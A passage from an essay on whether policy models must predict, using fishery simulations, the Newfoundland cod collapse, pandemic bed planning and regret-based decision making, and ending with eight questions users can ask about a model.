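Polhill and Edmonds agree that people have to decide anyway, and see no reason to think that individuals or committees can manage complex systems well without help. They mention the Naskapi of Labrador, who used animal shoulder blades to decide where to hunt. The anthropologist Omar Khayyam Moore suggested in 1957 that this made hunting random, so the animals could not learn to avoid the hunters. Symons and Boschetti could reply that random hunting is a good policy only if animals learn where hunters go, and that expecting animals to do so is itself a prediction.

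A rough forecast with an honest margin of error may well be better than unaided judgement. Tetlock's early experts, for example, did worse than simple rules. But even a rough forecast has to beat a baseline. Edmonds and Gershenson warn officials against asking for a prediction "however rough". Anyone who really meant that would accept random numbers from an impressive-looking program.

Reporting the full uncertainty in the cod estimates might have helped. Suppose that catch rates had implied a stock of 1.8 million tonnes and the survey 1.0 million. If a scientist reported only the midpoint, 1.4 million, the minister would see no sign of trouble. With both figures, the minister could see that a quota of 280,000 tonnes would take 16 per cent of the fish if the catch-rate estimate was right and 28 per cent if the survey was.

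Symons and Boschetti also doubt that a model can be good at explaining the past if it can't predict. Suppose a harbour has 100 moorings and any boat without one leaves. If there are 100 boats today, there could have been 100, 130 or 200 last year. The rule gives one future for each starting point but can give many possible pasts for the same outcome, so working backwards is less reliable than working forwards. However, they assume for this argument that the model represents the system well, which Edmonds doubts for most models of society.

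### Mapping what could go wrong

Edmonds and ní Aodha use an imaginary fishery to show how a simulation can find ways a policy might go wrong, without estimating how likely they are. Their program starts with plants on a grid of patches and lets plant-eaters and then predators evolve, until there is an ecology of species that eat one another. They save this ecology and rerun it many times from that point, varying the random events and the amount of fishing.

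The program ran 20 times at each level of fishing, for 1,000 steps each time. The average catch at the end was highest when boats tried to take 50 fish per step, so a manager who looked only at averages would choose 50. But at every level above 30, all the fish died out in at least one of the 20 runs.

The average catch hides the danger because catches in the runs where the fish survive make up for the runs where they die out. Suppose the fish survive in all 20 runs at a catch level of 30, so the average catch is 30. If they die out in six of the 20 runs at a level of 50, ending fishing for good in those runs, the average catch is still higher, at 50 × 14/20 = 35.

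Fish numbers in the simulation rise and fall unpredictably even when nobody fishes. Fishing creates a range of low population sizes in which the fish quickly die out, and heavier fishing widens that range. In longer runs of 5,000 steps, every level of fishing reduced the number of fish, and no level was completely safe for every species. When boats took 40 fish per step, emptying one patch after another affected the number of species differently from spreading the catch evenly.

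Levels of 30 or below may not be safe either. If the true chance of extinction at some level were 10 per cent, 20 runs would still produce no extinctions about one time in eight. More runs would reduce this problem, but not the larger problem, which is that nobody knows whether real ecologies behave like the simulated one. Edmonds and ní Aodha acknowledge this and claim only that such behaviour can't be ruled out.

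The result is still useful to a manager who had assumed that the level with the best average catch was also safe. Edmonds and ní Aodha add that a simulation can help design early warning signs, which managers can then measure in the real fishery. An obvious sign here would be a low total number of fish, which the cod scientists had failed to measure.

### Whether the alternatives also predict

*Negotiating a Future that is not like the Past* (Elsenbroich and Badham, 2022) makes a related proposal, that agent-based models should produce "justified stories", futures that follow from a theory and fit the available data but that nobody necessarily expects to happen. Its example is JuSt-Social, a simulation that planners in North East England used during the pandemic. Simulated people move around at random and infect those near them. The user adjusts how active people are under each set of restrictions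 until the program roughly reproduces past hospital admissions, then runs it forward to estimate how many beds the region will need.

Elsenbroich and Badham deny that this is prediction, because many different causes could have produced the same past admissions. That is a good reason for caution, but planners who prepare 300 beds because the program's output was about 300 are still relying on that number to be nearly right. By Edmonds's definition they are treating it as a prediction, and they can check it when the patients arrive.

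Planning under deep uncertainty relies even less on forecasts. Analysts call uncertainty deep when they can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities. In robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts simulate a proposed plan in thousands of possible futures, look for those in which it fails, and change the plan until it does acceptably in most of them. They often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

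Suppose a minister must choose between two fishing quotas without knowing the size of the fish stock. The figures are the value of ten years' catch, in billions of dollars.

| Quota | If the stock is small | If the stock is large | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Low | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The low quota has the smaller worst regret, so a cautious minister can choose it without giving any probabilities. But the figures 1, 10, 6 and 7 are conditional predictions, and somebody decided which two futures to consider. The choice also implies a probability, because the low quota is worth more on average only if the chance of a small stock is above 37.5 per cent. A minister who was 90 per cent sure of a large stock would have good reason to choose the high quota.

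Symons and Boschetti argue that even exploring a model's behaviour ends in better prediction, because people can then expect events they had not thought of before. Derbyshire and colleagues see a similar difficulty in replacing probable futures with "plausible" ones, since experts still have to decide what is plausible. The alternatives do reduce how much prediction a decision needs. For example, a manager can avoid a level of fishing that risks extinction without knowing next year's catch. But no government can prepare for everything that might happen, so somebody still has to judge which dangers are more likely.

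### Questions to ask about a model

Derbyshire and colleagues give modellers six principles, including being open about assumptions and considering how a model's use may change behaviour. Model users need questions they can ask without reading the program.

1. What did its builders design it to do, and has anybody tested it for the use I have in mind? A test for a different purpose doesn't count.
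2. What has it forecast before the event, and did it beat "no change"? Edmonds's standards for claiming prediction are a good guide to what counts as a record.
3. Which assumption would change the answer most if it were wrong? The modellers should be able to change it and show the new result. If they have never tried, they don't know how far to trust the old one.
4. What did the modellers leave out because they had no data on it, and who knows about it? In Newfoundland the answer would have included the inshore fishermen.
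5. If this is a "what if" result, does anybody expect the "if" to come true? Its starting point should at least match this week's figures.
6. Which part of the recommendation is a choice between values? The minister who set the 1989 cod quota at least said openly that he was protecting jobs.
7. If the model is wrong, how soon will we find out, and can we undo the damage? Polhill and Edmonds point out that some ecosystems don't recover when people stop harming them, so trying a policy to see what happens can be a very bad test.
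8. What would I do without the model, and what does that assume? If the answer is "the same as last year", that is a forecast too, and the user should ask the same questions about it.
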